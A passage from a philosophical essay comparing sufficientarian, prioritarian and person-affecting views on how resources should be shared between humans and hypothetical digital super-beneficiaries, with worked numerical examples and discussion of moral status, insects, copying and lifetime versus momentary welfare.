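Unlike egalitarians, sufficientarians do not object to the gap between a human at welfare 100 and a digital mind at 10,000 if both have enough. They usually give priority to raising beings to the threshold, so a threshold that humans can reach could stop super-beneficiaries from taking everything.

### From headcount to capped welfare

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1987 that we should maximize the number of people who have enough. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, point out several flaws in this headcount rule. A gain counts only if it takes someone across the threshold, so making everyone better off may not count as an improvement. The rule can also favour very unequal divisions when there is too little for everyone to have enough. With a threshold of 60, it would support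 taking ten units from a person at 10 to bring a person at 50 up to the threshold.

Roger Crisp's 2003 version of the sufficiency view gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, and among them it gives more weight to the worse off. Above the threshold, it doesn't matter who gets what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp puts the threshold at the point where compassion ends. We feel compassion for the poor and put them before the rich, but we feel none for the rich when they have less than the super-rich.

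We can write this view with two scores. If t is the threshold, the capped score is

C = g(min(w₁, t)) + … + g(min(wₙ, t)),

where g is the prioritarian curve and min(w₁, t) is the first being's welfare or the threshold, whichever is lower. The surplus score adds up all the welfare above the threshold:

S = max(w₁ − t, 0) + … + max(wₙ − t, 0).

The outcome with the higher capped score is better, and the surplus scores only break ties. The view therefore matches prioritarianism when everyone affected is below the threshold, and utilitarianism when everyone affected is above it.

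Prioritarianism with a lexical threshold keeps the capped score but also applies g to welfare above the threshold. ("Lexical" means that one consideration always comes before another.) On this view, moving one unit of welfare from a super-beneficiary at 10,000 to a human at 100 improves the outcome, whereas on Crisp's view it makes no difference.

### A floor for humans

If the threshold is set at 60 for illustration, 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries might start with nothing and have 10,000 units of resources to share. A human needs 60 units to reach the threshold and a super-beneficiary needs 0.06, so it takes 6,060 units to get everyone there. The remaining 3,940 go wherever they raise the surplus score most. Each unit adds 1,000 to the score if a super-beneficiary gets it and 1 if a human does, so the super-beneficiaries get them all. The humans stay at 60, and the super-beneficiaries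 average 4,000.

If the humans already had 100 each, the same reasoning would bring them down to 60 but no further, because no gain to beings who have enough could justify pushing a human below the threshold. Bossert and colleagues show that whenever there is enough for everyone, views of this kind pick the same distribution as utilitarianism with a guaranteed floor. They cite experiments in which this rule received more support than either plain utilitarianism or maximin. The subjects presumably had human societies in mind, so we can infer little about whether they would accept it in a society that included beings a thousand times as efficient.

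Losing 40 units each may seem a lot to ask of the humans, who are far worse off than the beings who gain. Huseby (2024), in *Sufficiency and the Distribution of Burdens*, discusses a similar complaint about climate change, that if everyone has enough, a sufficientarian may have no objection to placing all the costs on the worst off. Huseby defends a revised version that can also demand fair shares of burdens and benefits above the threshold. Prioritarianism with a lexical threshold also reduces the humans' loss if the priority is strong. At η = 2, each human keeps 76 units. With the logarithm, priority alone would leave each human only 9, so the threshold holds them at 60.

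Prioritarians doubt that compassion stops at any level of well-being. In an example from Holtug, half the population lives for 300 years and the other half for 100, and even the shorter lives reach the threshold. A drug could instead give everyone 200 years. On Crisp's view, the two outcomes are equally good, but many people would prefer the equal lifespans. Anyone who does has the same kind of reason to let humans keep some of their 40 units.

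### The basic income case

A sufficiency threshold protects humans only while there are enough resources for everyone to reach it. In Shulman and Bostrom's basic income example, digital minds could multiply so fast that they soon use up all the revenue the state can raise.

Suppose the state has 10,000 units to distribute, and the population of 1,000 super-beneficiaries keeps doubling, with each new one starting with nothing. After six doublings, the 64,000 digital minds need 3,840 units to reach 60 and the humans need 6,000, so the state can still give everyone enough. After seven, the digital minds need 7,680 units. They get all of it, because a unit does a thousand times as much for them, and on every smooth curve used so far this outweighs the extra weight given to humans for their lower welfare. That leaves about 23 units for each human. After eight doublings, the digital minds would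 need 15,360 units, more than the state has, and each human gets about one unit at most. Leximin would keep everyone equal at 28, but that level would fall with each further doubling.

After seven doublings, the headcount rule would instead bring 38 humans up to 60 units and leave the other 62 with almost nothing. If 60 units are the least a human can survive on, this is better than an equal split, which would give each human 23 units and save nobody. Hun Chung has objected that sufficientarians get such "lifeboat" cases wrong. Cato and Chung (2025) report in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* that Ben Davies replies that views other than headcount can get them right by considering the size of the benefits. Sixty units benefit someone they keep alive far more than 23 units benefit someone who dies anyway.

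Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to avoid exhausting the budget. The state could favour humans over digital minds with at least equal moral status and greater need, or it could restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. Similar restrictions on humans would infringe reproductive liberty. But Shulman and Bostrom think we would probably accept limits if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Parents might then have to post a bond that covers their children's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota.

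A threshold makes such a bond easy to set. In this example, the bond would be 0.06 units for each new super-beneficiary, and a mind that had received it could no longer push a human below 60. Prioritarians without a threshold cannot set such an amount, because on their view a being's claim to more welfare weakens as it becomes better off but never ends.

### Enough in worlds of different sizes

For a fixed population, adding up capped welfare ranks outcomes the same way as subtracting everyone's shortfall below the threshold, because the two totals always differ by the same amount, g(t) for each being. When the number of beings varies, that amount varies too, and the capped score rewards larger populations. The table compares worlds that use the same resources and, for simplicity, leaves out g and running costs.

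| World | Number with enough | Capped welfare | Total shortfall | Welfare above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans at 100 | 100 | 6,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 super-beneficiaries at 10,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 9,940,000 |
| 100,000 digital minds at 100 | 100,000 | 6,000,000 | 0 | 4,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 digital minds at 1 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 590,000,000 | 0 |

Headcount and capped welfare both favour replacing the humans with super-beneficiaries, only because there are more super-beneficiaries than humans. Capped welfare even ranks the ten million drab minds first. Minimizing shortfalls ranks the drab minds last and the other three worlds equal, with the surplus breaking the tie in favour of the super-beneficiaries. Every version also counts creating ten super-beneficiaries from spare resources as an improvement, although the humans may then have to come down to 60 for their sake.

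A single shortfall in either world would break the tie. If one of the 100 humans were at 50, the super-beneficiaries' world would be better, however good the other 99 lives were. Likewise, the human world would be better if every human were at 100 and one of the 1,000 super-beneficiaries were at 50. This gives sufficientarians a strong reason not to create digital minds in large numbers unless they can be nearly certain that none will fall short. The same reasoning counts against having human children, since some of them will fall below any plausible threshold.

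A high threshold protects humans well when they share resources with 1,000 super-beneficiaries. If the threshold is 99, there is just enough for everyone, and each human keeps 99 units. If it is 500, the humans cannot reach it, but the super-beneficiaries can with only 500 units between them, which leaves 95 for each human. However, every human with a welfare of 100 would then add a shortfall of 400, and no amount of welfare above the threshold could make up for it. Adding happy humans to a world of super-beneficiaries would therefore make it worse, even if the humans used resources that nobody else wanted. Humans should hope for a threshold just below their own welfare, but no sufficientarian argument requires the threshold to be there.

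### Critical-level sufficientarianism

*Critical‐level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert 2021) counts each life by how far its welfare, transformed by g, is above or below the threshold. This makes the threshold the critical level too, so if it is 60, adding a life at 50 makes the world worse. Large populations of drab lives never outweigh good ones, but the change also favours super-beneficiaries. If g leaves welfare unchanged, the human at 100 now counts for 40 and ten super-beneficiaries for 99,400, about 2,500 times as much. For a total utilitarian, they count for 1,000 times as much.

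Bossert and colleagues allow the critical level to differ from the threshold, but prove that it cannot be lower. To see why, suppose that the threshold is 60 and the critical level is 40. Each life at 50 then adds 10 to the score of those below the threshold. If two people are at 50 and one is at 70, the score is 20. Raising one of the two to 70 takes her out of the group below the threshold and cuts the score to 10. Because this score has absolute priority, the world would count as worse, although one person gained and nobody lost.

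The critical level can be set above the threshold, but as in the prioritarian version, this prevents replacement only if the level is so high (here above 11,100) that every life in either world makes that world worse.

The threshold also affects which objections from population ethics the view faces. With a threshold of 60, it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies the sadistic conclusion. Adding 17 people at 50 creates an unweighted shortfall of 170, while adding one person at −100 creates a shortfall of 160, so the view implies that adding the miserable person is better. Bossert and colleagues prove that their view avoids both conclusions only if the threshold is exactly zero and the critical level is above zero. But a threshold of zero is useless to humans who share with super-beneficiaries, since it lets the humans' welfare fall to zero.

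### The jump at the threshold

Critics object that the view attaches enormous importance to tiny differences. Suppose a human and a super-beneficiary are both at 60. Raising the super-beneficiary to a million is a great improvement if the human stays at 60. If the human loses a thousandth of a unit as a result, the outcome is worse than leaving both at 60. The view therefore violates the Continuity axiom, which prioritarian rankings satisfy. Cato and Chung think Continuity matters because we have no precise scale for measuring welfare, and a small error could reverse our judgement about nearly identical situations. Measurement errors are likely to be larger for digital minds than for people.

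Davies accepts Continuity in general but denies that it should apply to welfare alone. A sufficientarian might care about a threshold of autonomy, and two outcomes with almost the same welfare could differ greatly in how autonomous people are. Cato and Chung reply that this only moves the discontinuity from welfare to autonomy. Their example is a theory that first counts how many people have enough autonomy and then compares total welfare. If two people have exactly enough autonomy, taking the slightest amount from each makes the outcome worse, on this theory, than one in which both have enough autonomy but far less welfare. Cato and Chung prove that any headcount view of this general form violates Continuity, even when the threshold depends on welfare and other goods together.

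Another reply, from Lasse Nielsen, is that the objection relies on "empty numbers". We can always imagine adding one more unit to a number, but some values are satiable. A person who is fully autonomous cannot become more so, and a threshold at that point is not arbitrary. This would help humans in one respect. If justice requires only that everyone reach satiation, super-beneficiaries who have reached it have no claim of justice to the humans' last 40 units. But as Cato and Chung note, a value can rise and then level off without jumping at any point. Satiation explains why extra units stop mattering, but not why the smallest shortfall should outweigh everything else.

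Some views called sufficientarian avoid the discontinuity that Cato and Chung conclude sufficientarians must accept. According to *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), a weak sufficientarian can let the extra weight given to people below the threshold shrink gradually to zero at the threshold. This removes the jump, which critics find hardest to accept, but it also removes most of the protection for humans. Suppose that a unit of welfare for someone at w, below 60, counts (60/w)² times as much as a unit for someone above 60. A super-beneficiary who already has enough still gains 1,000 units from resources that give a human one. Humans would therefore lose resources until their own units counted 1,000 times as much, which happens at a welfare of about 2.

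### A threshold or strong priority

The table compares each human's welfare under a threshold of 60 and under strong priority (η = 2), when there are 100 units of resources per human and everyone starts with nothing. The last column combines the threshold with priority, as prioritarianism with a lexical threshold does.

| Super-beneficiaries per human | Threshold of 60 | Strong priority | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
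| 10 | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| 100 | 60 | 24 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The threshold does better than strong priority once there are more than about 21 super-beneficiaries per human, and it keeps its full effect up to about 667. Above roughly 1,600, everyone is below the threshold and the views coincide, so the threshold does not protect humans against unlimited copying.

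Crisp's view protects humans less than strong priority does when resources are plentiful. If there were 1,000 units per human and ten super-beneficiaries for each human, strong priority would give each human 760 units, while Crisp's view would still give 60. If every super-beneficiary is secure at 10,000, Crisp's view directs new resources to humans only until they reach 60, while strong priority does so until they reach 316. The bounded curve in *The Monstrous Conclusion* goes further, ranking one more unit for a human at 100 above any gain to a super-beneficiary at 10,000. This is absolute priority without a threshold, but as the digital population grows from nothing, the curve's protection fails before the threshold's does.

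### Enough for a digital mind

All these figures assume that 60 means the same for humans and digital minds. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2022) makes a similar assumption when it defines sufficientarianism as requiring at least two ranges of different priority on one continuum. Philosophers who apply sufficientarianism across time already face a version of this problem. According to *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation*, they must find thresholds that hold for different generations, which is harder than finding one for people alive at the same time. Digital minds may differ from us far more than our descendants will.

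We could start by defining enough as having one's basic needs met. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* defends the view that we ought to enable future generations to meet their needs for things such as drinkable water, food and health care. A digital mind needs none of these. We could instead say that any being has enough when it can meet the needs of its own kind, which for a digital mind might mean electricity and working hardware. But a human and a digital mind could then both have enough at very different levels of welfare, so we would lose the single number that made the floor easy to calculate.

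If we adjust the threshold to what each kind of being can typically achieve, super-beneficiaries need far more resources to reach it. At 60 per cent of their usual 10,000, their threshold is 6,000, which takes 6 units of resources each. Bringing 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries up to their thresholds would take 12,000 units, but there are only 10,000. If we measure shortfalls in units of wellbeing, the super-beneficiaries come first and the humans get 40 each, instead of the 60 they got under the common threshold.

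If we keep a common threshold, small errors about digital welfare can greatly change how much humans must give up. Suppose the threshold is 60, humans are at 60, and there are 50,000 super-beneficiaries per human. If the super-beneficiaries are at 61, as we believe, everyone has enough and humans need give up nothing. If they are really at 59, bringing them up to 60 takes 50 units of resources from each human, which lowers humans from 60 to 10.

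Autonomy may be a better basis for the threshold, since it does not depend on having a body like ours. Davies cites Liam Shields's proposal that people should have enough autonomy to develop and pursue their own view of the good. Both a digital mind and a human living beside it could meet that standard. But a world of 100 autonomous humans and a world of 1,000 autonomous super-beneficiaries would also both meet it, so a view concerned only with this threshold would give no reason for or against replacement. If we then settled the matter by total welfare, we would choose the super-beneficiaries, whose total would be a thousand times higher.

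## Who counts as worse off across humans and digital minds

Prioritarians need to know who is worse off to decide who gets priority, egalitarians to measure gaps, and sufficientarians to see who falls short of enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prioritarians' usual focus on human populations is problematic because it leaves out animals. The standards some philosophers have used to compare humans with mice and other animals can also rank humans against digital minds.

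### The same mind in a different material

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which Bostrom formulated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements them. This rules out the simplest way to put humans first, which would be to count welfare for less when it occurs in a computer. A companion principle covers beings that differ only in how they came into existence. If engineers reproduced a human brain in software so exactly that the copy thought and felt as the original did, we could not discount its welfare because it runs on silicon or because somebody built it.

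The principle does not apply to most super-beneficiaries, because their experiences would differ from any human's. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds could differ more from one another than a human mind differs from a cat's, so treating them differently from humans need not be objectionable discrimination. But they deny that a difference can justify treating a mind worse if the difference gives that mind a higher status or weightier needs. The principle therefore rules out one reason for favouring humans but sets no weights, so two people who accept it can still disagree about whether a human with a welfare of 80 is worse off than a super-beneficiary with 10,000.

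### Absolute welfare and share of capacity

On the absolute standard, whoever has less welfare is worse off. Humans are then worse off than super-beneficiaries, but mice are worse off than humans. Suppose a contented mouse has a welfare of 4 out of a possible 5, and a miserable human has 20 out of a possible 100. At η = 2, the mouse's next unit of welfare counts 25 times as much as the human's.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan finds such results absurd. *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett, 2021) recounts his argument that if animals had the same moral status as people, equality, priority and sufficiency would all favour mice over people, and we might have to leave expensive cheeses around for them. *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals* (Pacheco Faria, 2014) instead accepts the implication, arguing that egalitarians and prioritarians must give priority to animals because they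 are the worst off.

A human living beside super-beneficiaries is in the position of a mouse living beside humans. Anyone who claims priority for humans because their welfare is lower seems committed to giving mice priority over humans for the same reason. Crummett doubts that this would change much in practice. Humans can probably suffer more deeply than mice, so the worst-off humans are worse off than any mouse, and we can usually do far more for a human than for a mouse. The second reply should worry humans, because a unit of resources likewise does far more for a super-beneficiary than for a human.

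Peter Vallentyne, who called the transfers to animals the Problematic Conclusion, proposed comparing beings by their fortune, meaning their welfare relative to their capacities. The contented mouse is then at 80 per cent and the miserable human at 20 per cent, so the human has priority. But a human with a welfare of 80 out of a possible 100 is at 80 per cent, while a super-beneficiary with 10,000 out of a possible 20,000 is at 50 per cent. The super-beneficiary therefore counts as worse off, even though it has 125 times the human's welfare.

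Measuring how well off beings are by fortune gives humans some protection from replacement by a single being. If we add up the square roots of everyone's fortune, the human at 80 per cent counts for 0.89 and the super-beneficiary at 50 per cent for 0.71, so replacing the human with the super-beneficiary would make the world worse. But ten such super-beneficiaries would count for 7.1. A mind with a maximum welfare of only 1 would also count for more than the human or any one of these super-beneficiaries if its designer kept it at that maximum, because its fortune would be 100 per cent.

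Capacities are also easier to change in a digital mind. Vallentyne distinguishes a capacity, which a being can realize now, from a potential, which it can realize only after developing the capacity. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, but few have the capacity. A software update might turn potential into capacity overnight. If an update raised the super-beneficiary's maximum welfare from 20,000 to 40,000 and left its actual welfare unchanged, its fortune would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and its claim to resources would grow although it had lost nothing.

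### Weighting by moral status

Kagan's own solution is to let some beings count for more than others. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review of his book on animals, explains that he separates moral standing from moral status. A being has standing if it counts in its own right, and standing does not come in degrees. Status, which can vary, governs how we should treat a being that has standing. In his overview of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan argues that people have a higher status than animals because they have more of the features that ground standing. A sufficientarian who agrees can set a lower threshold for mice, so that we have little or nothing to correct when a mouse is below the human threshold.

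Humans would gain from a hierarchy with themselves at the top, but Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, a possibility he finds humbling but not unacceptable. He bases status on an individual's own features, such as its capacity for welfare and agency. A super-beneficiary at 10,000 has a greater capacity for welfare than any human, and it might also be better at planning and acting on reasons.

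Status may keep rising above the human level, even if all ordinary adults share the same status. Kagan considers a view on which status is constant across the normal range of human capacities, because he wants to avoid giving some ordinary adults a higher status than others. He finds it hard to see why only this range would be flat, and thinks it more plausible that there are several flat ranges, each with its own status, which leaves room for one above ours. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, call it "suspiciously self-serving" to place humans just above a threshold that gives us priority over every other animal and then deny that any engineered being could cross a higher one.

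The table shows how much the standard for who counts as worse off matters when beings share resources. One human and ten super-beneficiaries, each a thousand times as efficient as the human, again start with nothing and share 100 units of resources at η = 2. The human's capacity is 100 and each super-beneficiary's is 20,000.

| Standard | Human's resources | Each super-beneficiary's resources |
|---|---|---|
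| Absolute welfare, human gains count ten times as much | 91 | 0.9 |
| Absolute welfare, equal status | 76 | 2.4 |
| Absolute welfare, super-beneficiaries' gains count ten times as much | 50 | 5 |
| Share of capacity | 18 | 8.2 |

Share of capacity is the worst standard for the human, because filling a human's capacity takes 100 units of resources and filling a super-beneficiary's takes only 20. The exception is weak priority, under which it is slightly better for the human than absolute welfare. At η = 0.5, the human gets 2 units instead of 0.01. At η = 1, the two standards give the same result, because dividing welfare by capacity only subtracts a constant from its logarithm.

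Crummett tests Kagan's argument on beings who are better off than us. In many fantasy stories, elves have roughly the same psychological capacities as humans but live many times longer. The humans are much worse off over their whole lives, yet readers don't think that society should heavily favour them to compensate. An elven philosopher could reason as Kagan does and infer that humans have a lower moral status than elves. Crummett rejects this inference and suggests that people tend to discount inequalities that come from nature rather than from what somebody did. Luck egalitarians, who object to disadvantages beyond a person's control, think this is a mistake. Social egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson, who object to oppression and unjust hierarchy, think it is justified.

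If the tendency is justified, the mere fact that digital minds live longer or feel happier may not give humans a complaint against them. Digital minds differ from humans and mice in that engineers would decide how well off they can be, but choosing a high level does not in itself take anything from humans. A social egalitarian would have grounds to object if digital minds used their advantages to dominate humans. If the tendency is a mistake, humans have a claim against super-beneficiaries, and mice have the same kind of claim against humans.

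### Whole lives and single moments

The prioritarian formula counts lifetime welfare, so a being can be well off now and still count as badly off. Suppose a human gets one unit of welfare a year for 80 years, while a company runs a digital mind for one day at ten times that rate and then deletes it. The mind's lifetime welfare is 10/365, or about 0.027. Under the square root, its next unit weighs about 54 times as much as the human's, and under the logarithm about 2,900 times as much.

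During that day, however, the mind is ten times as well off as the human. If priority depended on momentary well-being, the human's next unit would weigh about three times as much as the mind's under the square root. Momentary priority would therefore protect humans from brief, blissful minds. It would not protect them from fast minds if, as Shulman and Bostrom think, subjective time is the right measure of what a longer life is worth. A mind that lives 1,000 subjective years at one unit a year is never better off than the human at any given moment, so momentary priority treats them alike. Lifetime priority favours the human, who has 80 units over a lifetime while the mind has 1,000.

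Momentary priority also gives odd results among humans. A woman who has had a very good life but is in pain at the dentist would take priority over a man who has been poor all his life but is enjoying his lunch. Most people would want to know more about their lives before deciding whom to help.

Lifetime priority also, oddly, makes a being's claim depend on what others plan to do with it. If the company intended to run the mind for eight years instead of a day, the mind's lifetime welfare would be 80 and it would be no worse off than the human. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead companies to erase minds very often, since a company can immediately replace an obsolete mind with a copy of the newest edition. The erased minds could be psychologically mature and capable of long lives, yet die young. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if this is a great deprivation, or unfair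 when others live out long lives, such minds may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

Giving priority to people with worse whole lives supports the short-lived mind's claim against humans. A second day for the mind at the same intensity would add about 0.069 to the sum of square roots, while an extra day for the human would add about 0.00015. But total prioritarians would rather delete the mind and start another, since a new mind's first day would add about 0.17. Restricting priority to fixed populations, as Parfit did, would block this replacement but not the short-lived mind's claim against the human.

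### Copying and splitting

If prioritarians value each life at the square root of its lifetime welfare, dividing the same welfare among more lives raises its total value, so they need to know how many digital minds there are. One mind with a lifetime welfare of 100 is worth 10, while ten minds with 10 each are worth 31.6 in total. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from.

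Humans who share resources with copies of a digital mind can get almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the copies count as one being or many. Suppose there are a million exact copies of one super-beneficiary for every human, all start with nothing, and η is 2. Humans get 0.003 per cent of the resources if each copy is a separate being, but 97 per cent if the copies are one being whose welfare is their total. Counting the copies as one being is hard to defend once they begin to lead different lives. One copy's pleasure doesn't relieve another's pain, just as a woman's pleasure doesn't relieve her identical twin's pain.

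Copying could also create new claims. A mind at 100 has only a weak claim to more resources, but if its copy counts as a new person with no welfare yet, the copy has a strong one. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem in politics. If people could duplicate themselves at will, rich people might win elections by making voters, so a society might require people to share their voting power with their copies. We could similarly treat each copy as if it had already enjoyed its template's past welfare. This would remove the incentive to copy to get a larger share, but it would be harsh on a copy that remembers a good life and now has nothing to live on.

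Splitting raises a further difficulty, because the value of the same welfare depends on how we count the people involved. Suppose a mind enjoys 50 units of welfare and then splits into ten successors, each of which enjoys 5 more. If all ten are the original person, that person has 100 units, worth 10 under the square root. If the original ceased to exist at the split and ten new people began, the eleven lives are worth about 29 in total. Some philosophers hold instead that ten people were there from the start and shared one mind until the split. Each of them then has 55 units, and their lives are worth about 74 in total.

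Rachael Briggs and Daniel Nolan argued that this last account creates a new kind of utility monster, even for people who simply add up welfare. On this account, the first 50 units in the example count ten times, so total welfare rises from 100 to 550. If the mind were going to split into a million successors, its pleasures before the split would count a million times, but would need no more resources than those of a mind that never splits.

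### Insects and very small minds

Designers of digital minds could choose between a few large minds and many small ones. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to run a mind, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total welfare. If it grows faster, a few giant minds do. They think it would be something of a coincidence if minds of human size were best. Priority for the worse off shifts the balance towards tiny minds. Suppose doubling a mind's resources triples its welfare. A utilitarian prefers one large mind with 3 units of welfare to two small minds with 1 each. A prioritarian who values each mind's welfare at its square root values the large mind at about 1.7 and the two small ones at 2 in total. This prioritarian would prefer the large mind only if doubling the resources more than quadrupled welfare.

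Vast numbers of small minds may already exist in insects. In a review of three books about consciousness and ethics in animals and machines, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine two claims they regard as familiar or reasonable. The ethical claim is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain. The scientific claim is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. About 10¹⁹ insects exist, so together they would have the capacity of 10¹³ humans, over a thousand times the number alive. Insect welfare might then be our highest ethical priority.

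Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong offer a parallel argument that applies to non-utilitarians. Many deontologists and contract theorists accept that beings with human-level or greater capacities for conscious practical deliberation deserve at least the same rights as humans. If AI systems soon have such capacities, exist in large numbers and have interests opposed to ours, these theorists too may have to give human interests much less priority. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong both accept that humanity deserves far less priority if certain common principles are correct, but they disagree about what follows. One is tempted to conclude that humans do not deserve the priority they usually receive, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle with that implication.

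Priority for the worse off can make the insects' case much stronger, depending on the standard for who counts as worse off and on the shape of the curve. The table assumes eight billion humans with a lifetime welfare of 80 each, insects with a millionth of that each, and that humans and insects are equally far below their own capacities. Since insects live much shorter lives, an insect with a millionth of our capacity may have less than a millionth of our lifetime welfare.

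| Measure | One insect compared with one human | All insects compared with all humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 1 millionth | 1,250 times |
| Sum of 1 − exp(−w/100), the bounded curve | 1.5 millionths | 1,800 times |
| Sum of square roots of welfare | 1 thousandth | 1.25 million times |
| Sum of square roots of fortune | the same | 1.25 billion times |
| Square roots of welfare, with insect status a millionth of ours | 1 billionth | 1.25 times |

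The bounded curve adds little because it is almost straight near zero, where every insect is. The square root is very steep there, so it raises the value of each insect a thousandfold. Measuring by fortune is the most extreme, since an insect that does as well as insects can is no worse off than a human who does as well as humans can. Jeff Sebo takes seriously the similar idea that the best possible ant life matters no less than the best possible elephant life. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that, on such principles, we should steer a runaway trolley towards a human stranger to save two ants.

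Of these measures, only weighting by status puts the insects nearly level with humans. But the same features that could justify giving insects a lower status than ours could also give digital minds a higher one, so humans cannot rely on this weighting against both insects and digital minds.

Elsewhere Sebo has accepted a "rebugnant conclusion", that in a forced choice between humans and ants, we should choose the ants if they would have more pleasure in total, other things being equal. He doubts the choice would be so simple in practice, because insects have very high infant mortality and it would be hard to ensure that their lives were good on balance, particularly without humans to look after them. If the average insect life is slightly bad, then adding trillions of insects makes the world much worse on any of these measures that can go below zero.

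## Priority owed to those who already exist

Total prioritarians count a unit of welfare in a new life just as they count one for somebody who already exists, so they could favor super-beneficiaries over humans even when distributing spare resources. On another reading of prioritarianism, we owe priority to people. The worse off someone is, the stronger her claim to a benefit, but she has a claim only if our choice could make her better or worse off. Never being created doesn't make a super-beneficiary worse off, so it has no claim to exist. Living humans do have claims, including claims to keep what they have.

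### One patient or two

In 2009 Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued that prioritarians overlook a moral difference between gains and losses within one life and those to different people. Parfit examines their argument with two medical cases. In the first, Jack is 40, ill and unconscious. One treatment would let him live to 70, and another gives him equal chances of living to 90 or to 60. In the second, Jill is ill too, and the doctors must give both the same treatment. The safe treatment lets both live to 70. With the risky one, either Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90.

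If we value each life by the square root of its length, the risky treatment raises the expected total by about 0.25 in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve thought the cases differed. When only Jack is ill, he risks losing ten years for his own chance of gaining twenty, but when Jill is ill too, he bears the risk and she gets the chance. They argued that treating the cases alike ignores the separateness of persons, the fact that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a burden. Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012) divides this into two objections, that prioritarians are insensitive to what we could justify to one person as being in her own interests, and to the competing claims of different people.

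Parfit replied that the difference can't lie in how good the outcomes are, since it is no better for Jack to live to 90 than for Jill to. The difference could lie in what the doctors ought to do, but prioritarians can explain that by giving priority to people with worse prospects as well as people with worse lives. The risky treatment gives Jack a life expectancy of 75 in the first case and only 65 in the second, where Jill's is 80. Otsuka answered that this version of prioritarianism still implies that the parent of an only child should choose the city, even though this is against the child's rational self-interest.

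Others doubt that the priority view fails to respect the separateness of persons. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) defends prioritarianism as a plausible response to that separateness and holds that the view at most disregards the unity of each individual. According to *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022), the argument against the priority view relies on intuitions about the worse off that are unrelated to separateness.

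Prioritarians can also talk about claims. Parfit distinguishes Claim Egalitarians, who think the strength of a person's claim depends on how well off she is compared with others, from Claim Prioritarians, who think it depends only on how well off she is. On either view, a human has a stronger claim to a benefit of a given size than a super-beneficiary does. We need a different case to see what happens to claims when our choice affects who exists.

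### Ann and Bob

*Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* (Nebel 2017) adapts a case from Otsuka. One person will come into existence, and we must choose between a safe option, A, and a risky one, B, without knowing which of two equally likely states of the world is actual. In the first version, the person will be Ann in state 1 and Bob in state 2, whatever we choose. In the second, our choice also affects which of them exists.

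| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, both versions | Ann at 49 | Bob at 49 |
| B, first version | Ann at 0 | Bob at 100 |
| B, second version | Bob at 0 | Ann at 100 |

B has the higher expected welfare, 50 against 49. Under the square root, however, A is worth 7 and B is worth 5 in both versions, and the same would be true if Ann were the person who would exist in every case. The sum of g(w) depends only on welfare levels, so prioritarians who use it must choose A each time.

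Nebel proposes person-affecting prioritarianism, a rule based on complaints. A person has a complaint against our choice if she would have fared better under an alternative and we did not maximize her expected welfare, calculated only over the outcomes in which she exists. Her complaint is stronger the more she loses and the worse off she is. We ought to choose the option that would lead to the weakest complaints, discounted by their probability. If nobody would have a complaint against several options, we ought to choose the impartially best of them.

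In the first version, if we choose B and Ann exists, she is at 0 and could have been at 49 under A. If we choose A and Bob exists, he is at 49 and could have been at 100 under B. He loses slightly more, but she is much worse off, so her complaint is stronger and Nebel's rule favours A. In the second version, if we choose B and Bob exists at 0, he can't complain that A would have been better for him, because he would not have existed under A. Nobody has a complaint against either option, so we should choose B for its higher expected welfare. If Ann would exist in every case, we should again choose B, but because it is better for her in expectation.

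The original case is awkward for egalitarians because Ann is worse off only than somebody who never exists, so there is no inequality between them. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, describes the apparent asymmetry that Otsuka discovered, in which prioritarians can explain the intuitive judgement but egalitarians seem unable to. Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey had offered an egalitarian explanation, on which fairness applies to the distribution of people's expected welfare as well as their actual welfare.

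Nebel objects that this could lead a doctor to make a child worse off for nothing. Suppose that a patient's child will be Cat, at welfare 1, with a probability of 55 per cent, and otherwise Dan, at 81. The doctor can ensure that the child is Cat, but her welfare would then be 0 or 80 instead of 1 or 81, with the same probabilities. Suppose we score each possible child's expected welfare, given that the child exists, by adding its square root, and then weight the result by the child's probability of existing. Intervening scores 42 and doing nothing scores 41.6. Yet if the doctor did nothing and Cat were born, she would have no complaint, since she would be better off than if the doctor had intervened and no worse off than anyone else.

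Nebel's rule is about what we ought to do, not which outcomes are better, so it can forbid replacing humans even if a world of super-beneficiaries would be better.

### Claims in the three choices

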